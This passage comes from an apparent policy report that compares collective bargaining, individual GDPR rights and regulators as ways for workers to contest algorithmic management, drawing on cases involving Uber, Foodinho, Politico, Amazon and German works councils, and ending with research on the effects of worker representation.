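| Royal Mail, 2023 | Tracking data used against staff | Parliamentary committee; critical report, no order | 3 months from first hearing to new terms | No, but the rules for managers did |
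| Nanterre, 2025 | AI pilot before consultation ended | Urgent judge; committee won | Sued in 2024, ruling in February 2025 | Suspended until consultation ended |
| Créteil, 2025 | Generative AI without consultation | Urgent judge; committee won | Ruling in July 2025 | Suspended until consultation ended |
| Nanterre, 2026 | New programs without consultation | Urgent judge; committee won | 10 weeks from lawsuit to ruling | Company paused the rollout itself |
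| Paris, 2026 | Copilot without consultation | Urgent judge; committee lost | Ruling in February 2026 | No |
| Hamburg, 2024 | ChatGPT allowed without consent | Labour court; council lost | Urgent ruling in January 2024 | No |
| Bologna, 2020 | Ranking penalised illness and strikes | Court; unions won | Sued in 2019, ruling in December 2020 | Already withdrawn |
| Palermo, 2023 | Unions not told how the system worked | Court; unions won | Ruling in 2023 | No, but unions got information |

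The easiest breaches to prove were missed procedural steps. The PEN Guild needed to show only when a tool appeared and that it had received no notice. A French committee could point to its own minutes. The lack of human oversight at Politico was almost as easy to prove, because management's witness said that no editor reviewed the reports. Proving that breach would have been much harder if an editor had glanced at each report for five seconds.

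Promises about what the data was for were the hardest to enforce. Royal Mail and the CWU both said the tracking data was for balancing workloads, and both could point to weekly meetings where managers and union representatives used it that way. But a local manager could use the same map later the same day to question a worker about a stop. Photographs eventually proved some breaches, but only because managers had posted the evidence on the wall.

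In these cases, every remedy that affected the software stopped its use. No arbitrator or judge changed a weight, a target or any other part of what a system optimised. This is partly because of what the claimants asked for, since someone who complains about a missing consultation will naturally ask for a consultation. It is also much easier to order a company to switch off a tool than to order a redesign and check the new version.

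Clauses with a measurable result avoid some of this difficulty. Under the earlier clause on busy hours, an arbitrator could count a rider's missing hours and order the company to pay for them without requiring changes to the software. If the payments were large enough, the company would have its own reason to change the system. No case in the table has tested a clause like this.

The legal routes were mostly faster than arbitration, although American consultation law can be just as slow. The dispute over Endurance's truck cameras took almost four years to reach a ruling. The French committees also had a remedy that worked during the dispute. But they had to rely on a right to be heard, whereas Politico's journalists had a contract that let them bargain and hold the company to a standard for what it published. This is probably why only the Politico case ended with a tool permanently removed.

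### What publicity leaves out

Nine cases are too few to estimate how often unions win, and they are not a random sample. Arbitration is usually private. The Politico award is well known because the union that won it put out press releases, and most of the published detail about the arbitrator's findings comes from those releases. An employer that wins has less reason to publicize a dispute with its own staff.

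Suppose unions take 100 AI disputes to arbitration and win 40. If 90% of the wins become public but only 20% of the losses do, the public record will contain 36 wins and 12 losses, and a reader would conclude that unions win 75% of the time. These figures are invented, but even a smaller gap in publicity could make it look as if unions win most of their cases when they lose most of them.

This problem should affect court cases less, because judgments are easier to find and employers' law firms like to tell clients about victories. The union side won five of the seven court cases in the table, and both losses attracted attention. But commentators still prefer new or surprising rulings, so after the first few French suspensions, another one may not have seemed worth an article, whereas a refusal in Paris did.

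Some successes also go unreported. A union representative may phone a manager about an unannounced tool and have it withdrawn by the end of the week. Such cases cost both sides the least and may be the most common way a clause works, but they leave no arbitration award. The public record could therefore overstate how often unions win formal disputes and understate how often they get what they want without one.

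Dozens of NewsGuild contracts have some language on AI, but Politico's is the only one known to have produced an award against an employer's AI tools. The actors' union has not announced any award over digital replicas. The other news companies may be obeying their contracts, settling complaints privately, or using AI in ways that their weaker clauses allow. The NewsGuild could find out by asking each local how many AI grievances it has filed, how long each one took, and whether the employer changed the tool. It could publish the totals, including losses, without naming anyone.

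## Comparison with individual rights and state regulators

Even without a union or a collective agreement, workers can challenge an AI system by using their own legal rights or by complaining to a public authority. But the best-documented cases took years, and few clearly changed how the software treats current workers.

### Two rights in data-protection law

In Europe, workers who exercise their rights individually rely mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The right of access entitles a worker to a copy of her data and, if a company makes automated decisions about her, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Unions also use this right to audit software from outside.

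She also has a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly serious way. Losing an account that provides her income would normally qualify. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a statute allows it or she has explicitly agreed, but it generally has to offer her human review and a chance to contest the result.

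In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for employers to avoid this right by having someone click "approve". It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A supplier's "reliability score" that an employer follows nearly every time would probably count as one too.

Both rights apply to the self-employed, so they are especially useful to drivers. FNV, a Dutch union federation, argued for years that Uber's drivers were employees and that the taxi industry's collective agreement should therefore cover them. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to treat them all as employees, according to Eurofound's *Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026). The same court had already ruled for Uber drivers who relied on data-protection law.

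### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Those earlier cases, two against Uber and one against the Indian ride-hailing company Ola, began in 2020. The drivers mostly worked in Britain but sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. They had the backing of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, the group that later worked on the Oxford pay study.

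In one Uber case, drivers wanted their data and an explanation of how the app matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). In the other, drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud wanted to know why it had closed their accounts. According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers asked about trip allocation, an earnings profile and a "fraud probability score".

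The Amsterdam District Court gave them only part of this in March 2021. It found that Ola had used an entirely automated process to penalise a driver's pay, according to a Financial Times report reprinted by LatestLaws. A month later, in a separate case, the court ordered Uber to reinstate several dismissed drivers (UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021)). Because Uber had not appeared to defend itself, that order is weak evidence of what drivers could win in a contested case.

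On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal largely granted the drivers' requests in all three of the original cases. In the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) considers the rulings highly significant for the disputed "right to an explanation". Uber had argued that its risk team in Kraków investigated every suspected fraud by hand, but the court found no sign that this was much more than a symbolic act. According to WageIndicator, the court had no examples of the team talking to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

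Uber now had to tell the drivers which factors had led to their dismissal and roughly how much each counted. It gave two of them only more detail about the human review that the court had just called symbolic. In October 2023 the district court therefore ruled that Uber owed them €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days of non-compliance (ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*). The judge suspected that Uber might be withholding information to avoid revealing its business model. A third driver had received a sufficient explanation, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

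After about three years, one driver had an explanation and two had a claim to a lot of money. The 2023 rulings required Uber to explain its decisions, but not to reopen an account or change the fraud software. They are useful to a union because they establish that factors and weights can be part of a proper explanation. But the drivers needed a union, a specialist data group and lawyers to get this result, so calling the route individual is a little misleading.

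### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU gave a more general answer in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor, and she wanted to know why. *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have led to a different result.

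Rider A in the earlier example scored 0.78, and rider B chose first with 0.81. Under this ruling, the company could give A a good explanation by telling her that she would have tied with B if she had accepted 60% of her offers instead of 50%. That is more useful to her than the formula, because she could check whether the company had counted her refusals correctly, or accept more orders next month. But she would have no right to demand that acceptance count for less than 30% of the score, and if she accepts more orders, the company gets what it wanted from the system.

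The court also held that a company claiming the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. Employers can therefore no longer refuse access just by claiming a trade secret, although someone still has to bring the case.

### Italian orders to Deliveroo and Foodinho

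A regulator can demand the whole formula without waiting for a worker to sue. In the summer of 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. Deliveroo had not properly explained its shift algorithm to about 8,000 riders, and its app collected too much data on them (Hunton's *Italian Garante Fines Deliveroo 2.5M Euros for Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*). The app recorded their location every 12 seconds, and Deliveroo kept the records for six months (Willkie, 2021). The authority ordered the company to check regularly that its algorithms gave correct results (A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies*). Deliveroo had already withdrawn the ranking that the Bologna court condemned.

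Foodinho had to verify that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, and to prevent the misuse of ratings from customers and restaurants. The company challenged the fine, and a Milan court annulled it as excessive because it came to 7.29% of Foodinho's annual worldwide turnover. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, then sent the case back and said that a judge could change the amount of a fine as well as cancel it (Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise*). An employer can therefore spend years disputing the size of a fine while riders keep using the app.

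Inspectors returned in December 2022, after the rider Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. An employee had disabled his account, and the system automatically sent him a message about it. Over several visits, the inspectors recorded how the score worked by then, which allows a comparison of the software before and after the 2021 order.

The formula no longer included acceptance rate or feedback from restaurants. But in Florence the weight of customer ratings had more than doubled, although Italy's privacy authority had specifically told Foodinho to guard against their misuse. In November 2024 the authority fined the company €5 million over the data of about 35,000 riders (GDPR Enforcement Tracker) and again ordered it to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro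 for rider data breaches* (2024).

Practice had therefore changed, but not consistently as the authority wanted. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the order, because the Bologna ruling of 2020 had also made such rankings legally risky. The inspections had some quick effects. Garante Privacy records that Foodinho published a new privacy notice nine days after the first visit. Foodinho also asked its Spanish parent to remove two grounds for blocking an account, "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating", which the software listed although Foodinho said it never used them in Italy.

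The long gap between visits was a bigger problem. The authority inspected Foodinho in July 2019 and did not return until December 2022. Foodinho began testing facial recognition on its riders in November 2020 and stopped in July 2022, so no inspector saw it in use. The 2024 decision banned Foodinho from processing riders' biometric data and gave it 30 days to delete what it had (University of Padova Human Rights Centre).

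### The Dutch fine on Uber

The largest penalty for managing workers by software came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber just under €825 million. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, filed a complaint with the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

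It found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software, without human involvement, suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says most suspensions were brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income.

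Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. This is one of the clearer changes of practice in these cases. But the violations ended in or around 2022, long before the fine, so Uber may have changed its software for several reasons, including the cases in Amsterdam.

A fine of this size should worry other companies if it is upheld on appeal. But the money goes to the Dutch state, so a French driver who lost a month's income in 2019 gets none of it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

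Worker Info Exchange International filed another collective action in Amsterdam in September 2026, for drivers in seven countries. It argues that Uber's dynamic pay and trip allocation are unlawful automated decisions, and asks the court to stop the harm and award compensation (TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). If it wins, individual rights would for the first time have been enforced against the part of the software that determines what drivers earn. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations (MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers*, 2026).

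The claimants commissioned the consultancy Oxera, which estimated that real hourly pay fell by £3.44 for affected British drivers and €7.15 for affected Dutch drivers. The British figure is close to the drop of about £3 in the Oxford study, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Worker Info Exchange was involved in both.

### Hiring software in New York and quotas in California

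Most American workers have no equivalent of the GDPR, so they depend more on specific laws and the agencies that enforce them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is one of the few with an audited record. An employer that relies heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote must have the software tested for bias every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates ten business days' notice.

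The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most often selected group. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer could keep using the software, though another anti-discrimination law might prevent this.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city enforced the law. The responsible agency had received two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff, reviewing the same companies, found at least 17 possible cases. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right agency.

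Earlier research had suggested the same. A team led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted a bias audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge whether theirs does. An applicant who hears nothing after sending a résumé can hardly know that she has grounds for a complaint, so an agency that waits for complaints will receive very few.

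California's warehouse-quota law, in force since January 2022, regulates an objective more directly. Large warehouse employers must give each worker a written description of any quota they must meet. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers can also request 90 days of data on their own work speed. At least four other states have passed similar laws.

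In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations, because it had not given workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas and instead compared each worker with her colleagues. The Commissioner considered this exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Amazon appealed. The fine was for missing notices and did not require Amazon to slow the pace of work, but a worker who has her quota in writing can show when it leaves no time for a break.

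These laws may also be less durable than they look. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026), state legislators introduced more than 350 bills on AI at work in 2025. But that year the president ordered the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### The AI Act's later start

The EU's AI Act should bring more continuous supervision. Developers of high-risk employment systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy and design their products so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. A worker will be able to ask her employer to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects her. Fines for violating these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

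In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to delay these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring and management software. Under the same deal, the duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

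The later start matters because the act generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A hiring program that a supplier launches in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from most of these duties for years. Employers say they need the extra time because the technical standards are late, which is a fair reason to delay the duties for new products but doesn't justify exempting old ones indefinitely. A union could ask its employer to apply the same duties now, since the act doesn't prevent agreements from giving workers more protection.

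### The routes against the six tests

| Test | Bargaining | Individual rights | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | As much as the agreement or local law grants | Factors and weights behind one's own case, though Uber withheld them from two drivers | Inspectors got Foodinho's formula, with the weights for Florence |
| Expertise | Scarce in local unions; some employers must pay for an expert | Drivers relied on a union, a data group and lawyers | Strong in Italy; New York City missed most of the problems auditors found |
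| Power to change the system | Politico ended two tools; Hermes changed its pay software | No proven change to a system in the Amsterdam cases | Can order changes, but Foodinho raised the weight of customer ratings |
| Speed | Two months' notice promised at Politico, 21 months to settle | About three years to the Uber and Ola appeal rulings | About two years for each Foodinho decision, six for the Uber fine |
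| Coverage | Workplaces or industries with an agreement | Everyone the GDPR protects, including the self-employed | Everyone the law covers, including job applicants |
| Durability | Usually until the agreement expires | As long as the statute, but each worker has to claim | As long as the statute, if the agency keeps checking |

Bargaining has its clearest advantage in changing a system already in use. A court decides whether a decision broke the law, and a regulator can require a company to stop doing something illegal. Neither would normally tell a lawful delivery app to spread its busy hours more evenly, but a union can ask for that because its members want it. Unions have seldom won such terms so far, so this advantage is still mostly potential.

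Collective bargaining should also be better than state inspection at continuous monitoring. A shop steward who meets managers every month will usually notice facial recognition before an inspector who comes every three years. But weekly meetings at Royal Mail did not stop managers from misusing tracking data. A committee also needs access to the logs and some idea of what to look for in them.

Bargaining covers far fewer people, since few workers in the American sectors most exposed to AI have a union. Even a strong union does little for applicants whom the software rejects, because they never join the workforce it represents. Local Law 144 is at least meant to protect them. Its notices may not help much if nobody reads them, but the city can improve enforcement without first persuading every employer to recognise a union.

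Collective bargaining is also poor at securing minimum standards. A union may reasonably give up some privacy for higher pay, and a weak one may have to. Statutory rights still protect a member who would have preferred to keep her privacy, but they can change too. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 lets companies make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, so a British driver now has a weaker right than the one the Amsterdam cases relied on.

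It is unclear which route is fastest for an ordinary worker, because access requests and grievances that end quickly seldom become public. Uber in Britain comes close to a fair test. Uber recognised the GMB union in 2021, and GMB may represent drivers who lose access to the app. Meanwhile, ADCU was helping other drivers to sue. A useful comparison would record how many drivers got their accounts back by each route, how long they waited and whether Uber changed its software afterwards. It would also have to allow for the possibility that drivers with the hardest cases went to court.

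### Why unions need the other routes

The three routes are less separate in practice than in the table. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme collected the complaints that led to the Dutch fine, and in California a local worker centre, the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, helped with the Amazon investigation. Regulators need people who know what happens on the warehouse floor. Workers also need organisations that can pay for a lawsuit to enforce their individual rights, as ADCU's members found. The European Trade Union Confederation is working with Worker Info Exchange International on the new claim over pay (ETUC, *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm*, 2025).

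Inspections by regulators also give unions information they can use in negotiations. The most detailed public account of how Foodinho scores its riders, including the weights it uses, came from one such inspection. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, a post from a European digital-rights network, invites unions in other countries where Glovo operates to use the decision without repeating the investigation. Scores differ between cities, so these unions would still have to check whether the local version is the same. The information rights in the Platform Work Directive and Spain's Riders Law should make such checks easier.

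Legal rights also limit what unions can agree to. In case C-65/23, a German company wanted to try out Workday, a cloud-based personnel program. Its works council signed an agreement that let the company send certain staff data, such as names, start dates and work phone numbers, to its American parent for the test. The company also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. An employee who chaired the works council sued for €3,000.

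In December 2024 the CJEU held that a works agreement must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including the rule that a company may use only the personal data it needs. The employer and the works council usually know best what their workplace requires, but judges must be able to review their agreement in full. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee who had brought the case €200 for losing control of data that the company had sent beyond what the agreement allowed. He had by then dropped his objection to the agreement itself, so the court did not decide whether its terms were lawful.

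A works council might accept constant location tracking of couriers in return for a bonus. If the company needs a courier's location only while she is carrying an order, the agreement cannot make the rest of the tracking lawful, and a courier who voted against it can sue. German employers had often treated a works agreement as a secure legal basis for using staff data, and they may offer less for one now that it gives them less certainty. That would weaken works councils in bargaining, but the alternative would let a majority sell the privacy of colleagues who disagreed.

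## Effects on workers, employers and people outside the agreement

A clause that looks strong can change very little, so research on outcomes has to compare workers or workplaces. Most of this research covers call monitoring, industrial robots and data analytics, because few AI clauses are old enough to study. Representation generally seems to help the workers who have it, and it does not usually stop employers from adopting technology. Its effects on everyone else are less certain and sometimes bad.

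### Monitoring and exhaustion in call centres

Software has recorded and timed call-centre staff for decades. In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) analysed a survey of 1,894 unionised workers at six American telecommunications companies. The workers rated how much their union helped with monitoring, training, discipline and schedules, and reported how often they felt burned out. Workers who rated their union one standard deviation more helpful than average scored about 0.21 standard deviations lower on this measure of exhaustion, roughly a drop from the 50th to the 42nd percentile if scores follow a bell curve. Differences in monitoring accounted for a little under half of this association. Workers who found the union helpful were more likely to say that managers used call data to develop their skills and that their targets were reasonable.

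The survey cannot show that the unions reduced exhaustion, because burned-out workers may rate everything at work more harshly, including their union. Only 5.4% of the 34,959 workers in these bargaining units took part. One of the four questions about the union's helpfulness was also about fair monitoring, so the measure of helpfulness overlaps with the means by which unions are supposed to reduce exhaustion. Hertel-Fernandez's finding that members covered by more clauses feel more influential has a similar weakness.

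Every respondent had a union, so the study compares more and less effective unions and provides little evidence about what happens without one. It shows, however, that having a union does not guarantee good monitoring. Workers gave an average answer of 1.96, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, when asked whether monitoring data helped to develop their skills.

Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. In both, worker representatives protected staff privacy and some freedom over how to do the job, but they used different powers, including codetermination, data-protection law and established forms of cooperation. "Legal rights are crucial", Doellgast said in an interview with Greco (2023). Because representatives succeeded at both companies, the comparison shows that more than one legal system can support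 these protections, but not how much weaker the protections would have been without representatives.

Newer software may be weakening protections that unions won long ago. Many contracts require "just cause" for a dismissal, and a union could once answer a recording of one bad call by pointing to the worker's good record over the year. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), O'Brady says that managers who want to fire someone can now search AI-written transcripts for every mistake that person has made. Even the best workers make mistakes, and arbitrators often do not realize that the manager went looking for them. One union agreement forbids keyword searches of calls, and O'Brady's team found workplaces in Germany and Italy where managers may monitor teams but not individual workers.

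Remote work makes outcomes harder to measure. Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim (2026) found that local unions had "uneven success" in resisting employers who used home working as a source of control. According to O'Brady, workers file fewer grievances because they fear losing permission to work from home. A union that judged its AI clause by counting grievances might therefore conclude that workers were satisfied when they were afraid to complain.

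*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the ILO, has the widest collection of cases. They include Las Vegas hotels and casinos, facial recognition at the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, and a union of content moderators in Kenya. The paper concludes that talks about AI work better when employers cannot easily move the work elsewhere, workers have a collective voice, and unions include workers in weaker positions. This seems plausible, but the paper set out to examine places where worker representatives had become involved. Testing the conclusion would require also studying workplaces where nobody managed to start talks.

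### Two arguments about investment

Economists have long worried that strong worker representation discourages investment, a concern known as the hold-up problem. Suppose a warehouse can buy a sorting machine for €1 million that will save it €1.4 million. Once the machine is installed, the company cannot get its money back, and staff can threaten to strike unless they receive half the savings. The company would then keep €700,000 and lose €300,000 on the purchase. If it expects this, it will not buy the machine, even though the machine would have created €400,000 for the two sides to share. Consultation can also cost the company money by delaying the machine.

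Both sides would gain if staff could credibly promise to take no more than, say, €200,000. The problem should also be smaller for software that a company rents by the month, because the company can cancel the licence if staff demand too much.

The opposite argument is that bargaining helps employers learn what workers know. A warehouse clerk may know that one supplier's labels are always wrong and that a colleague corrects them by hand. The new machine will fail unless somebody tells the company, but the clerk may keep quiet if she thinks it will use her knowledge to replace her. A representative who can enforce a promise to protect jobs makes it safer for her to speak. O'Brady makes a similar point about call centres, where frightened staff without a union do not tell managers what is going wrong with a system.

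Either argument can hold in a particular firm, so the question is which effect is larger. High adoption would not answer it, because representation can also raise wages and so give employers a reason to replace workers with machines. Researchers therefore have to look at jobs and training too.

### Technology adoption in Europe

In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. About a quarter had a union, a works council or another official body representing staff. After adjusting for size, industry, country and other characteristics, the researchers found that workplaces with such a body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics. The difference for robots is fairly large relative to the 7% of all surveyed workplaces that used them, while 45%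 used data analytics.

These are correlations, and a well-run company might have both good labour relations and modern equipment. To get closer to a cause, Belloc and colleagues used an Italian law that gives employees the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 staff. They compared firms within five employees of that limit, which should otherwise be much alike. Firms above it were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have such a body and 5.7 percentage points more likely to have invested in advanced digital tools, such as cybersecurity and big-data analytics. They also trained more of their staff and showed no sign of hiring or losing people at a different rate.

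The result for digital tools is almost too good. If the law affected investment only through the representative bodies, their effect on a firm that set one up would be:

5.7 / 9.3 ≈ 0.61, or 61 percentage points

Only about a third of the firms below the limit had made such investments, so to account for the estimate, a body would have had to make them almost universal. Part of the estimate may be due to chance, or managers may consult staff more once staff have the right to organise, whether or not they use it. Rules on dismissal and on support for firms in difficulty also change at 15 employees. The researchers tested for such effects, but the size of the result is still a reason for caution.

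The effect on robot purchases is unclear. The estimate was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 2. Only 1.3% of firms in the wider Italian sample had bought robots, so that range includes both a steep fall in purchases and more than a doubling.

By contrast, an earlier German study by Genz and colleagues, which Belloc and colleagues discuss, found that plants with works councils used fewer digital technologies, except where many jobs were physically demanding. Research on how unions affect ordinary capital investment is also mixed, and several studies find that unions reduce it.

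The data favour the trust argument, at least for European staff bodies, though not by a wide margin. The link between representation and technology was stronger in countries where unions and employers set wages centrally. Workplace representatives in those countries have less power to claim the return on a new machine, which suggests why the hold-up problem may matter less in Europe. American local unions often bargain over both wages and technology, so the European result may not apply to them.

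### German workers after the robots arrived

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants. Some of the plants bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. The researchers matched each worker there with a similar one in a plant that bought none, and did this separately for plants with and without works councils. Their main estimate is a difference between two differences:

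council effect = (robots − no robots, with council) − (robots − no robots, without council)

After robots arrived, a works council raised a worker's chance of staying at the plant by about 4 percentage points. For comparison, about 12% of workers across all the plants had left after three years. Workers aged 55 and over gained most, because they had more trouble finding new jobs if they lost theirs. Their chance of having a job anywhere was about 2 points higher with a council. In plants without a council, pay for workers doing routine manual tasks fell by about 3.5% after automation. ZEW's *Technologisation* reports that councils prevented this fall.

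The councils made the most difference where employers could easily find replacements. Where labour was scarce, companies kept their experienced workers with or without a council. This fits the idea that representation mainly protects workers with little bargaining power in the labour market.

Employers also seem to have done well. After the robots arrived, plants with councils produced about 30% more value per worker than similar plants without them, compared with about 12% more beforehand. Plants with councils also trained more of their staff while the robots were coming in, and a larger share of the robots they bought were the big, fenced-off kind that tend to be more productive. But each of these comparisons covers fewer than 270 observations, and Findeisen and colleagues treat them as descriptive. The estimate of the earlier gap is so imprecise that the true figure could already have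 been 30%.

The estimates for workers are more convincing, because the method removes any fixed difference between plants with and without councils. They would still be biased if plants with councils tended to buy robots while expanding and plants without councils tended to buy them while cutting costs. The researchers adjusted for other investments and for plant size and got similar results. The findings may not carry over to AI, because a robot arrives on a known date and replaces specific physical tasks, whereas a language model may spread through an office before anyone has decided to introduce it.

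### AI in firms with works councils

Direct evidence on AI comes mostly from asking people what they have noticed. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025 and works council members at 233 of them. Productivity had risen because of AI according to 76% of managers and 62% of council members. Managers who saw gains reported several uses for them:

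| Use of the productivity gain | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Better products and fewer errors | 82% |
| Less overtime | 70% |
| More demanding jobs | 68% |
| Less intense work | 47% |
| Fewer staff | 40% |

Every company in the survey had a works council, so nobody can tell from the table whether councils steered the gains away from job cuts. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative, because about half the councils reported regular involvement in new technology and the rest had to fight for it. In the 2024 survey, staff were more willing to accept AI where the council was involved. That may be because involvement builds trust, or because managers are happier to involve the council when a tool is harmless.

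*Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (2026), which analyses another survey of German works councils, is also fairly positive. Many council members reported a lighter workload after AI arrived, and jobs had increased slightly after two years, possibly because growing firms adopt AI sooner.

### The dockworkers' agreement of 2025

Representatives in the German plants mostly influenced how automation happened. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, has also blocked some automation. Its members struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63, according to Fortune (2025).

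The contract bars equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* describes the other terms, as union leaders presented them:

- New technology needs early local talks, a 30-day demonstration and the consent of both sides. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator decides.
- It may not reduce staffing or hours.
- Each gantry crane in the container yard needs at least one ILA worker, who may operate it remotely.
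- Automation and AI may not do clerical work.
- An employer that breaks the contract may have to pay $10,000 a day into a fund for dockworkers.

The daily payment is a remedy that the Politico journalists apparently lacked. The terms still allow a good deal of automation. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that semi-automated cranes need fewer people than conventional ones, even with the extra job employers must now add for each crane. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 such cranes, which would guarantee 36 jobs, but probably not for the people who drove the old machines. In New Jersey, the new jobs are in maintenance.

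Importers, exporters and their customers had no vote on the contract. The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, estimated that it would cost employers at least $35 billion, compared with $18 billion for the previous one. Most of that is presumably pay and benefits, and the estimate does not give a separate figure for the automation rules. Some of the cost will reach consumers through shipping charges.

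How much the rules themselves cost depends on how well automated ports work, and their record is surprisingly poor. infonews.ca's *Report says ports need automation to boost efficiency* cites a 2021 OECD report that found automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, and a 2017 McKinsey survey in which automation cut labour costs but lowered productivity by up to 15%. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found mixed effects, including one port where automated equipment was slower than conventional equipment.

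Some evidence supports the employers. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), from the alliance that negotiated with the ILA, describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing modern cranes, with an equal rise in hours worked. USMX is an interested party and chose this single example, but it suggests that semi-automation can help when a port has no room to expand. The contract allows that kind of crane, so the example is a better argument for semi-automation than against the ban on full automation.

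Judging by past performance, the ban probably harms the public less than its critics fear. The rule against clerical AI is harder to defend, because it applies however well the software works. A truck driver paid by the trip loses money whenever paperwork holds her up at the gate, and the dockworkers' contract gives her no way to object. A rule protecting the clerks' jobs and pay would have served the union's members without ruling out faster service at the gate. A different union represents dockworkers on the west coast, and PMA's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) quotes terms from their contract that let employers introduce labour-saving devices, including robotic ones.

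### Patients, customers, applicants and contractors

The clearest evidence of harm to outsiders comes from the German robot study. Plants with works councils kept more of their existing workers but hired significantly fewer new ones, and total employment grew no faster than in other plants. Protecting older workers' jobs may therefore have reduced openings for younger applicants. Society may reasonably prefer that outcome, since younger workers found new jobs more easily, but those applicants had no representative when the plants made their decisions. Findeisen and colleagues also report that, among represented staff, councils limited the earnings gains of non-production workers.

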